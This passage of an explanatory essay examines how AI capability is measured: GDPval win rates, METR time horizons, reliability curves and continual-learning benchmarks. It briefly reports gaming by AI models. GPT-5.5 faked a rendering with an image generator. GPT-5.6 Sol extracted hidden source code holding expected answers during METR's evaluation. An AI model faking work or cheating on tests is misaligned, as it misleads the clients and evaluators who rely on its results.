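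A GDPval score is harder to convert into a share of tasks that AI can do. A score of 74% means that graders liked AI's work at least as much as the professional's 74% of the time. AI may still be able to do the tasks in the other 26%, because even if its work were exactly as good as the experts', it would lose about half the time if graders always had to pick one.

The 74% figure also doesn't mean that AI can do 74% of the work behind those $3 trillion in wages. Patwardhan and colleagues counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by factors such as importance, were digital, so a substantial part of a "digital" job can be physical. They matched GDPval's tasks to only 208 of the nearly 19,000 tasks in O*NET. They also left out work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people.

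*Work Agents* (2026) recommends interpreting a score together with the exact test procedure, including the tools and checks around the model. On GDPval, telling GPT-5 to check formatting and correctness more carefully raised its win rate by five points. The choice of judge can matter much more. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators on older models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom, which a judge could have caught only by opening the 3D model. The AI judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so AI-graded rankings such as Artificial Analysis's are more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how much work they can do.

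### Reliability and cost

A score of 75% could mean that AI always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest, or that it succeeds three times out of four on every task. In the first case, a manager who knows which tasks AI gets right can hand those over without checking the results. In the second, someone has to check everything, and the AI would get a weekly report right four weeks in a row only about 32% of the time.

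Failures probably cluster to some extent, since GDPval win rates varied a lot by occupation. Every model had low win rates in some occupations, while in others models came close to matching experts. Some failures are also much more serious than others. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, for reasons such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. That is at most about two in every hundred pieces of work, a rate that a marketing department might tolerate but a hospital could not.

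The need to check also removes most of the apparent savings. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts on GDPval and 474 times cheaper, counting only the model's own time and fees. Patwardhan and colleagues then considered an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

Expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

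Experts averaged 404 minutes doing a task themselves and 109 minutes reviewing a model's work. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the total time with AI comes to about 360 minutes, which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o, a weaker model, slowed the expert down. Even if a model worked instantly and never failed, an expert who still spent 109 minutes on each review would be only 3.7 times as fast. The calculation slightly understates AI's benefit because it ignores the review that human work often gets too, and because reviewers would probably speed up with practice. It also overstates the benefit in one respect, since it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

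Computing costs also matter on freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5, which succeeded on 15.8% of them. A buyer who tried it on every project could therefore spend up to about $950 on AI per success, more than the average of $633 per project for a freelancer. Actual spending was lower because many projects finished under the limit. But AI is not necessarily cheaper than people on the projects it can do, unless the buyer can tell in advance which ones those are.

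### What the tests leave out

All the tests described here favour work that is done on a computer and produces something a grader can examine. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam all exclude physical work. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded tutoring because it requires interaction with the client, project management because it requires a team, and search engine optimisation because the results take too long to appear. In all three tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the AI receives one set of instructions and delivers one set of results with no conversation along the way, whereas an employee can usually ask about an unclear request. HiL-Bench, a separate test from Scale Labs, measures whether agents notice missing information and ask good questions about it. The best model scores about 80%.

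Some of these omissions may make AI look less capable than it is. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end software development because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web viewer, but programming is one of AI's strongest skills. A sample that matched the real freelance market might therefore have given a higher automation rate. GDPval's exclusions mostly have the opposite effect, since unwritten knowledge and dealing with people are probably harder for AI than writing reports. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared tests of AI agents with the distribution of human work and found systematic mismatches between the work developers concentrate on and the work that accounts for most labour and economic value.

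It is harder to estimate how much of the economy the tests leave out. GDPval samples 44 of the 831 occupations for which Patwardhan and colleagues calculated total wages, or about 5%. They chose occupations with high total wages, so the share of pay is larger. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and Upwork is a small part of the labour market. Neither fraction is a share of the economy, and adding them would count some kinds of work twice. The tests provide no evidence about AI's coverage of mainly physical jobs, such as plumbing.

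## How long a piece of work must the AI be able to finish?

Most of the tasks in these tests take a person a few hours or days, but much paid work consists of longer projects. A system that can write any chapter of a technical manual might still be unable to write the whole manual. Several definitions of powerful AI therefore specify how long the work must be. Amodei's requires tasks lasting up to weeks, and METR's requires complicated projects lasting months.

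### From t-AGI to time horizons

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested attaching a length of time to the term AGI instead of arguing about a single threshold. In his "t-AGI", t is how long human competitors get to do a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) cites his example of a one-month AGI, which outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month of working time (167 hours). A one-hour AGI has to outperform them only when they have an hour. Ngo thought a one-month AGI would necessarily surpass people at writing large software applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries.

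METR, where Kwa and West worked, developed the idea because AI systems were mastering each new test faster than the last, and there was no common scale for comparing old models with new ones. Kwa and colleagues used human working time as the scale. Their measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They put GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes.

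An AI with a time horizon of one month could still fall far short of one-month AGI. METR measures time horizons on tasks mostly in software and AI research, and an AI needs to succeed at them only half the time. Ngo's standard for one-month AGI covers intellectual work in general and requires the AI to beat most experts.

Neither measure is about how long the AI itself runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so they might finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. Amodei doesn't make clear whose time he means, and the difference is large because he also expects AI to work 10 to 100 times faster than people. If "weeks" means human time, a 40-hour job would take his AI between 24 minutes and four hours. If it means the AI's own time, a one-week task would take a person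 between ten weeks and about two years. Human time is the more natural reading, since he compares the AI to a smart employee.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The method has five steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original set had 170. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to pick out a particular type of file from four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data to a new format by working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.
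2. Time skilled people on the same tasks. METR's contractors had about five years' experience on average and spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to unusually slow attempts than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no usable times, researchers estimate the length.
3. Run the AI on each task several times, originally about eight, and mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
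4. Fit a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. Find the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the two published horizons.

The curve is a logistic function, an S-shape that falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time people take, h is the AI's 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two makes as much difference as going from ten hours to twenty.

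METR's results for GPT-5, released in August 2025, are enough to work out the whole curve. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, reports a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025). The longer time is 5.5 times the shorter, or 2.45 doublings. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so 2.45 × b equals the natural logarithm of 4, which makes b about 0.57. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%. The formula gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

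These percentages are averages over different tasks. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, where GPT-5 should succeed about half the time. It always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Constant and falling failure rates

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simpler explanation of why AI fails on longer tasks, which is that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. If so, its success rate halves each time the task grows by one 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work would have a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

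In this model, the 80% horizon is always ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, much longer than METR's figure of 25 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model of March 2025, was closer to the prediction, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he explains that Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible model in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. The parameter k is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if it falls. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, usually about 0.6. The table shows all three models applied to GPT-5, each assuming a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

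| Model | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Chance of success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 29 seconds | 25 minutes | 26% |
| Constant failure rate | 2 minutes | 44 minutes | 9% |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 7 seconds | 21 minutes | 23% |

The logistic and falling-rate models give similar results except at very high reliability. Hamilton found that they fit METR's data about equally well, but Ord reports that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. So nobody knows the 99% horizon of any current AI model, even roughly, although a lot of useful work requires that much reliability. A note by one of the original paper's main authors, published by METR (2026), estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

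The failure rate can fall during an attempt even if agents don't get more careful. If some tasks are much easier than others of the same length, the hard ones produce most of the early failures, and the attempts still going later are mostly at easy tasks. GPT-5 always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, which suggests that this explains much of the fall. That pattern also counts against the idea that random slips cause most failures, since random slips would give every two-hour task a similar success rate.

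### How large is the reliability gap?

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap has since seemed to grow. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. A buyer who needs work to be right four times out of five could therefore rely on it only for tasks of about an hour.

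Some of this gap comes from the choice of curve. AI models occasionally fail at very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter everywhere, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR (2026) tested this by counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The gap shrank from about tenfold to about fourfold.

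*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues instead that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but real tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the success rate by more than the easy ones raise it. Because the true 80% horizon could be twice the published figure or a tenth of it, a definition of powerful AI that required 80% reliability would be hard to apply.

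The people METR hired weren't very reliable either. Only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. METR says many of the failures had irrelevant causes, so these figures probably understate what skilled people can do. Still, few human employees would meet a demand for 99% reliability on month-long projects.

### The 2026 results

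In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the best model of February 2026 would have reached about three hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12. METR had added tasks in the meantime, so the two horizons are not strictly comparable, but the extra tasks are unlikely to explain most of such a large difference. According to the METR note, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

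Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November. They added tasks that take people far longer than the older ones and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

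Twelve hours is about a day and a half of work, so at a 50% success rate on checkable software tasks, Opus 4.6 met the "hours" part of Amodei's definition and was just reaching the "days" part. Later models have probably gone further, but the older set of tasks can't measure how far.

Kinniment and colleagues add in their report's title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". One reason is a shortage of long tasks. The 2026 version of the older set had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more and none took more than 30. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those 31. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, few tasks remain that can show where its limit is. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. From May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that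 set were unreliable.

A few tasks can make a big difference to such an estimate. Leaving out METR's public tasks, about 15% of the set, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. METR thinks this is probably because a handful of the public tasks are optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at, rather than because the model had seen the answers in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

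Longer tasks also take a lot of human time to make. Three people each spending a month on a single task would add up to about 500 hours, a fifth of all the human time that went into the original study.

Cheating also makes a model's horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how well METR caught these attempts and how it counted them, so the result partly reflected a judgement about what counts as doing the task.

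### Objections to the measure

Horizons get a lot of attention outside METR. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading, and accepts many of the criticisms below as limits on what a horizon means.

**The tasks are mostly software.** METR later found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. If Opus 4.6 had the same disadvantage, its 12-hour horizon would shrink to about 7 to 18 minutes for that kind of work. METR replies that horizons also grow exponentially in other fields, though from different starting points. *WeirdML Time Horizons* supports this using another set of tasks. It found a doubling time of 4.8 months, but a horizon of 38 hours for Opus 4.6 instead of 12. The pace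 of improvement therefore seems to vary less across tasks than the horizons themselves. Even in software, length doesn't always predict difficulty. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between AI's success rate and a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved.

**The tasks are too clean.** They come with complete instructions, and a program can check the answers. Developers can train AI by trial and error on such tasks, so AI may be unusually good at the kind of work that is easiest to test. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. They found that AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length, though it was improving about as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones. But even their messy tasks had automatic scoring, and METR later found that AI's performance drops substantially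 when people judge the work as a whole.

Kinniment and colleagues responded by adding tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this sort of work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. However, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

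**Estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain.** METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the set are probably shorter than METR thinks, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Other corrections would raise the horizons. METR ignores failed human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that including them lengthens horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, since an error that affects all models equally doesn't affect the trend. The trend could still be wrong if METR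 gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test.

**Equal proportional increases in task length may not be equal increases in difficulty.** Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming METR's relationship between length and difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This unevenness might exaggerate some of the earlier progress, but it can't explain the fast growth since March 2025, because the best horizon was already about an hour by then.

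**Experienced employees are faster than METR's contractors.** Most of the people METR timed were new to the material, like a freelancer on the first day of a job. On some of METR's own programming tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and that AI's results matched what the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held for longer work, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours of an experienced employee's time. This could help explain Hong's finding that even the strongest models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

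### What months would add to days

Kwa and colleagues chose to focus on a one-month horizon partly because new employees often start to be useful after about a month. The instructions for a one-day task can contain nearly everything the worker needs. Over a month, a worker has to learn how the organisation's systems fit together, find out whom to ask, and perhaps discover that the original request was a mistake. An AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn these things as a new employee does, which would remove much of the experienced employee's advantage. But it might not retain what it learned for the next project.

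Some long jobs are just many short jobs. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Many projects are somewhere in between, with steps that have to happen in order. Suppose a job consists of 20 one-day steps, and an AI gets each step right half the time. If one mistake ruins the job, the AI will finish about one job in a million. To finish half of them, it would need to get each step right 96.6% of the time. But if someone can check each day's work and have the AI redo it when it is wrong, the same AI will need an average of two attempts per step, or about 40 for the whole job. Since AI works quickly, this could still take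 less time than a person. A short horizon is therefore a much more serious limitation when mistakes stay hidden, for example when a bad design decision in the first week causes trouble only in the fourth.

AI can also do some of this checking itself. Kwa and colleagues examined failed attempts by two older models. GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model, o1. In half of its failures, o1 gave up too early.

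People may still be better at recovering from mistakes over a long job. Hamilton estimates k at about 0.37 for humans, which means their failure rate falls faster during a task than AI's does. If a person and an AI had the same 50% horizon, these estimates would give the person a 20% chance of completing a task ten times that long and the AI a 6% chance. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the human figure combines people of different abilities, which, as Ord points out, can make the failure rate seem to fall even if it is constant for each person.

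Most month-long projects involve other people, whereas METR's older tasks are all self-contained and include no conversation with a human. According to the METR author's note, a three-year horizon could mean either that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project if it gets the same feedback from a manager, or that it can do the job with no feedback at all. A definition that requires AI to complete projects lasting months would need to specify which.

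## Must the AI remember and keep learning on the job?

An AI that can finish a month-long project might still start the next one with no memory of the first. Amodei's definition allows this, but Hendrycks and colleagues treat long-term memory as a basic part of intelligence and found that AI systems fall far short in this area.

Persistent knowledge is information that a system keeps and can use in later sessions or jobs. Continual learning means that the system also gets better at the job itself. A video editor who remembers that a client hates fast cuts has persistent knowledge, and one who chooses better clips in June than in January has learned. An AI could keep a perfect record of every instruction and still choose dull clips, while an experienced editor may have forgotten most past episodes and still have far better judgement than a beginner.

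### Where the knowledge sits

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tests AI agents on linked office assignments, describes every kind of learning from experience with one formula:

(θ_new, s_new) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and s is everything the system keeps outside them, such as notes. The symbol e is the new experience, and U is the procedure that turns experience into changes. In current commercial agents, θ stays the same and only s changes.

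Most of a model's knowledge is therefore in fixed weights. Training them is very expensive, but the developer pays once and every copy gets the result. However, this knowledge stops growing when training ends, and it never included what a particular firm keeps private. Using the model doesn't add to it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights don't change when a user praises an answer.

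A model can also use whatever is in its context, meaning the text and other input it processes with the current request. Given twenty of a client's past edits, it may infer the client's preferences and follow them. This in-context learning is quick, but the provider has to hold intermediate results for the whole context in the memory of expensive chips. Models also tend to get worse at using a context as it grows, and the context eventually fills up. Simple software then drops the oldest messages. Other systems use a method called compaction, in which they summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, but the summary can leave out a detail that matters later.

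Notes and databases outlast the session. The agent writes down what seems useful, and software later finds the relevant entries and puts them back into the context. Storage is cheap and people can correct the notes, but the agent has to process them again each time it uses them. The method fails if the agent didn't record something important, the search misses it, or the note is out of date. *When Memories Get Good* argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could together work like learning on the job, even if nobody finds a good way to update weights.

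Updating the weights after release might capture skills that are hard to put into words, and it wouldn't take up any context. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, a problem researchers described in 1989, in which training on something new destroys older abilities. This happens because a network uses the same weights for many skills, and ordinary training changes them to reduce errors on the new examples, even if that ruins the old skills.

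There are several partial remedies. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, train the model to keep giving its old answers to old questions, or leave the existing weights alone and add new ones. They can also penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks:

Quantity to minimise = error on new task + λ × Σ importance × (new weight − old weight)²

The model forgets if λ is too small and can't learn much if it is too large. Learning from one working day is harder still because the day provides so little data. According to *When Memories Get Good*, attempts to train on such data usually cause forgetting or have to be very small. The reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton is more optimistic, calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He and Khurram Javed have founded a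 company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning.

Even if a model could learn without forgetting, users could still teach it bad behaviour. Transformer warns that bad actors could easily make a model racist if it updated itself after every piece of feedback. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* adds that firms would need to protect private data, test for lost abilities and be able to undo a bad update. Safety testing would also become harder. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that government institutes test a fixed model and can rely on the result until the next release. A model that changes every day could start to behave differently from the one they tested.

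### Patel and Amodei on the video editor

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks the lack of continual learning is a major reason AI hasn't taken over more work. He explained this view in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), after spending more than a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for producing his show. In early 2026 he raised it with Amodei in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

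Patel's example was his own video editors, who spend months learning his tastes, his audience's tastes and how to balance them. He said AI does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript. That task involves only text, which should suit a language model, but he still hires people for it because he can't help the AI improve as he would help an employee. He asked when an AI would be able to pick up the skill an editor has after six months.

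Amodei replied that AI could get the same understanding by looking at Patel's earlier interviews and edit history, reading viewers' comments, and asking him and his staff questions. He thought one obstacle was that models couldn't yet use a computer reliably enough. He also said that people who use AI for programming rarely complain that it hasn't spent a year at their company.

Patel thought programming was a special case because a codebase serves as a written memory of the project, and he doubted that many other jobs have one. Amodei used the same point to argue that a model doesn't need to learn on the job if it can read a codebase and learn what takes an engineer six months to learn.

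Both points seem right, so the answer probably varies by job. A codebase contains nearly everything the program does, and an engineer can run tests to check whether a change works. An archive of finished videos shows which clips the editor kept, but not why, and much of what Patel told his editors was probably never written down. Employers could fill in some of what's missing by recording more conversations and asking staff to explain their choices, although that takes time and some experts can't explain what they do.

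Amodei argued that broad training gives a model much wider knowledge than any person has, and that in-context learning supplies much of the rest. He compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, but called it "a little weaker and a little short term". He thought the two might be enough for his "country of geniuses", though he said there could be gaps. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning itself within a year or two.

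The size of the context matters a lot. Amodei compared a million tokens (words or parts of words) to days or weeks of human reading. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, enough to fill 20 contexts of that size even if the employee only read. Patel doubted that contexts would grow enough. He said they had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but not much since, and that people reported that models got worse at very long ones. Amodei considered this an engineering problem, which can arise when developers train a model on shorter contexts than they later offer to users. An AI may not need to keep all 20 contexts, since human editors forget most of what they see and hear.

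Patel finally asked when he would have no preference between an AI and a human editor after each had worked for him for six months. Amodei guessed that this would happen in one to three years, with about even odds, and was at least 95% sure it would happen within ten.

Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, goes further than Amodei in its reply to Patel's original essay, arguing that continual learning in Patel's sense doesn't matter for the current path of AI because larger systems of the existing kind will become indistinguishable from human learners. Patel still disagreed in August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He imagines a series of beginners learning the saxophone, each of whom has one session and then writes notes for the next. He suggests that none of them will ever play well, however many take a turn. The analogy is strongest for skills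 that the model lacks. A model that already edits well is more like an experienced saxophonist joining an unfamiliar band, who could learn a lot from the previous player's notes.

### What preserved reasoning did on ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 give some idea of how much a model loses when it has to rely on notes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep during a game. It scored 99.9% with an alternative that preserved its hidden reasoning and used compaction when the conversation got long.

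The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is almost as large when the settings match. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with notes and 98.6% with software that preserved its reasoning. With that same software and reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7%. Memory therefore made much more difference than extra thinking. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

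OpenAI had already investigated the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the benchmark's official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

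These results support part of each side's case. Astra's notes were unusually precise, and it invented an algebraic shorthand for them, but it still lost more than a third of the available points by relying on them, as Patel would expect. But a better record of its own reasoning fixed the problem without any change to its weights, as Amodei would expect.

The test does measure a kind of learning, because the score depends on how few actions the AI needs in an unfamiliar game compared with people. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when run at the maximum setting with its reasoning preserved. But it only had to remember what it learned for one game, with fixed rules and a definite goal. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an AI could learn an employer's taste over six months, or remember it afterwards.

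### Does experience make AI better at its work?

A good way to test whether an AI learns on the job is to run it through the same series of tasks twice, once with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped before each task. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) did this in six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one series, the AI answers 40 questions about a database with obscure names and inconsistent formats. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

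The main measure is how much of the possible improvement the AI achieves through experience:

Gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Asawa and colleagues measured the gain from memory as a share of the points an AI was missing without it. An AI that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it picks up 15 of the 60 missing points. The best gain in the study was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in context. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with plain context, at $18.40 per run, but only 8.6% with a more elaborate memory system called ACE, which cost $62.80 per run. Another memory system, Mem0, did about as well as plain context. The researchers found that accumulated memory often did harm, because agents drew false general lessons or held on to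 outdated beliefs. They didn't test any method that updates weights.

The benefits also varied a lot by field. The best system clearly learned from experience in sales forecasting and in monitoring radio signals, but hardly at all in software engineering. One possible reason is that an agent with no memory can reread the code, which would fit Patel's point about codebases. But the system may also have failed to learn things that would have helped, as it seems to have done in the study's epidemiology tasks.

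Experience may make AI faster without making its final work better. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents a series of machine learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents that remembered earlier problems led those that started afresh by 24.0 points out of 100. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still benefited from their memory. Part of the early lead comes from the scoring, since an agent gets zero until it has a valid solution and the agents with memory produced one sooner, by about nine minutes for Kimi K3. Qin and colleagues also gave agents written insights from earlier tasks. Relevant ones changed how the agents started and what they tried, but didn't consistently improve the final result.

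Half an hour is too short for some advantages of experience to appear. An editor's work is better by the sixth month, and perhaps the client has to correct less of it. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) uses longer sequences of 100 subtasks in each of five fields and lets agents build up a store of reusable skills. It too compares agents that work through the sequence with agents that do each subtask independently.

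*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to an office job. Its 120 tasks cover 89 professional roles, and each task has five levels, with later levels drawing on earlier ones. In one task, an engineer reviews the flaws in a chip design, then diagnoses a bug, adapts the repairs, checks security and finally writes a list of known faults for customers. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed only 47.7% of levels and completed 23.3% of tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure.

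The scoring is severe, so those figures may not mean poor learning. A level has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. If mistakes were independent, an agent that met 97.5% of requirements would pass only about half the levels. Failing one level also counts as failing all the later ones. Of the levels it reached, Opus 5 passed 66% of second levels and 70% of fifth levels, although later levels have more requirements. It may have learned as it went along, or the tasks it was still working on may have been easier. According to the paper, measuring the value of retained knowledge would require another run with the agent's memory reset before each task.

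Every agent in that study had fixed weights. As of early December 2026, no major laboratory appears to have released a flagship model that updates its weights through use. Amodei's forecast of a year or two has not expired, since two years from the interview would be early 2028. Gradient Flow guesses that such learning will first become common in high-volume, valuable work where feedback is clear. Video editing for one client is low-volume work, and the feedback is not very clear.

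### A six-month test

The most direct test would be to give an AI and a new hire the same job, instructions and amount of feedback, then compare their work on day one and in month six. Judges would not know who had done which work. The test would need several people and several employers, because one hire might be unusually good or bad.

The work may get easier or harder over six months, so the test also needs newcomers. In month six, a new human hire and a copy of the AI with its memory wiped would do the same assignments as the experienced human and AI.

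| Comparison in month six | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Experienced AI and wiped copy | How much the AI gained from experience |
| Experienced person and new hire | How much a person gains from experience |
| Experienced AI and experienced person | Which of them the employer should prefer |
| Experienced AI's results on day-one tasks, then and now | Whether it has forgotten anything |

The employer should also change an important preference partway through to see whether the AI keeps following the old one. The costs should include the AI's computing bill and the hours people spend correcting each worker.

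Suppose the person's work improves steadily from 50 points to 80 over six months, while the AI's improves from 70 to 75. The AI is better for almost five months, so a three-month trial would favour it, even though the person is better by the end of a six-month trial. If the AI had started at 85, it would have been the better choice throughout without learning anything. A definition of powerful AI should therefore probably set a standard for work in month six, rather than require a certain amount of improvement. It also shouldn't require the weights to change, because an employer has no reason to care whether the AI's knowledge is in its weights or in a file.

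Developers often release new models within six months. If the employer switches to a newer one, the AI's work may improve even though it has learned nothing on the job. The test should therefore use one version throughout, and perhaps include a second trial with upgrades, since a real employer would probably upgrade.

Testing a single AI against a single person could also understate what AI can learn. Patel pointed out in the interview that copies of an AI can share everything they know. A thousand copies working for one day would have 1,000 days of experience between them, about four years of one person's work. If the knowledge is in notes, every copy can have it almost immediately. But Patel also argued, in a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, that there are limits. The first thousand AI consultants might each learn a great deal, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth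 might see nothing important that the others had missed.

Sharing would help least with the things Patel's editors learn, because copies working for other clients would learn little about his taste. Some of what they did learn would be confidential, and those clients might not want competitors to benefit from it. Copies could also share mistakes. If one wrongly concluded that audiences hate long answers, thousands of others could start cutting them.

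## How much can the AI do without human supervision?

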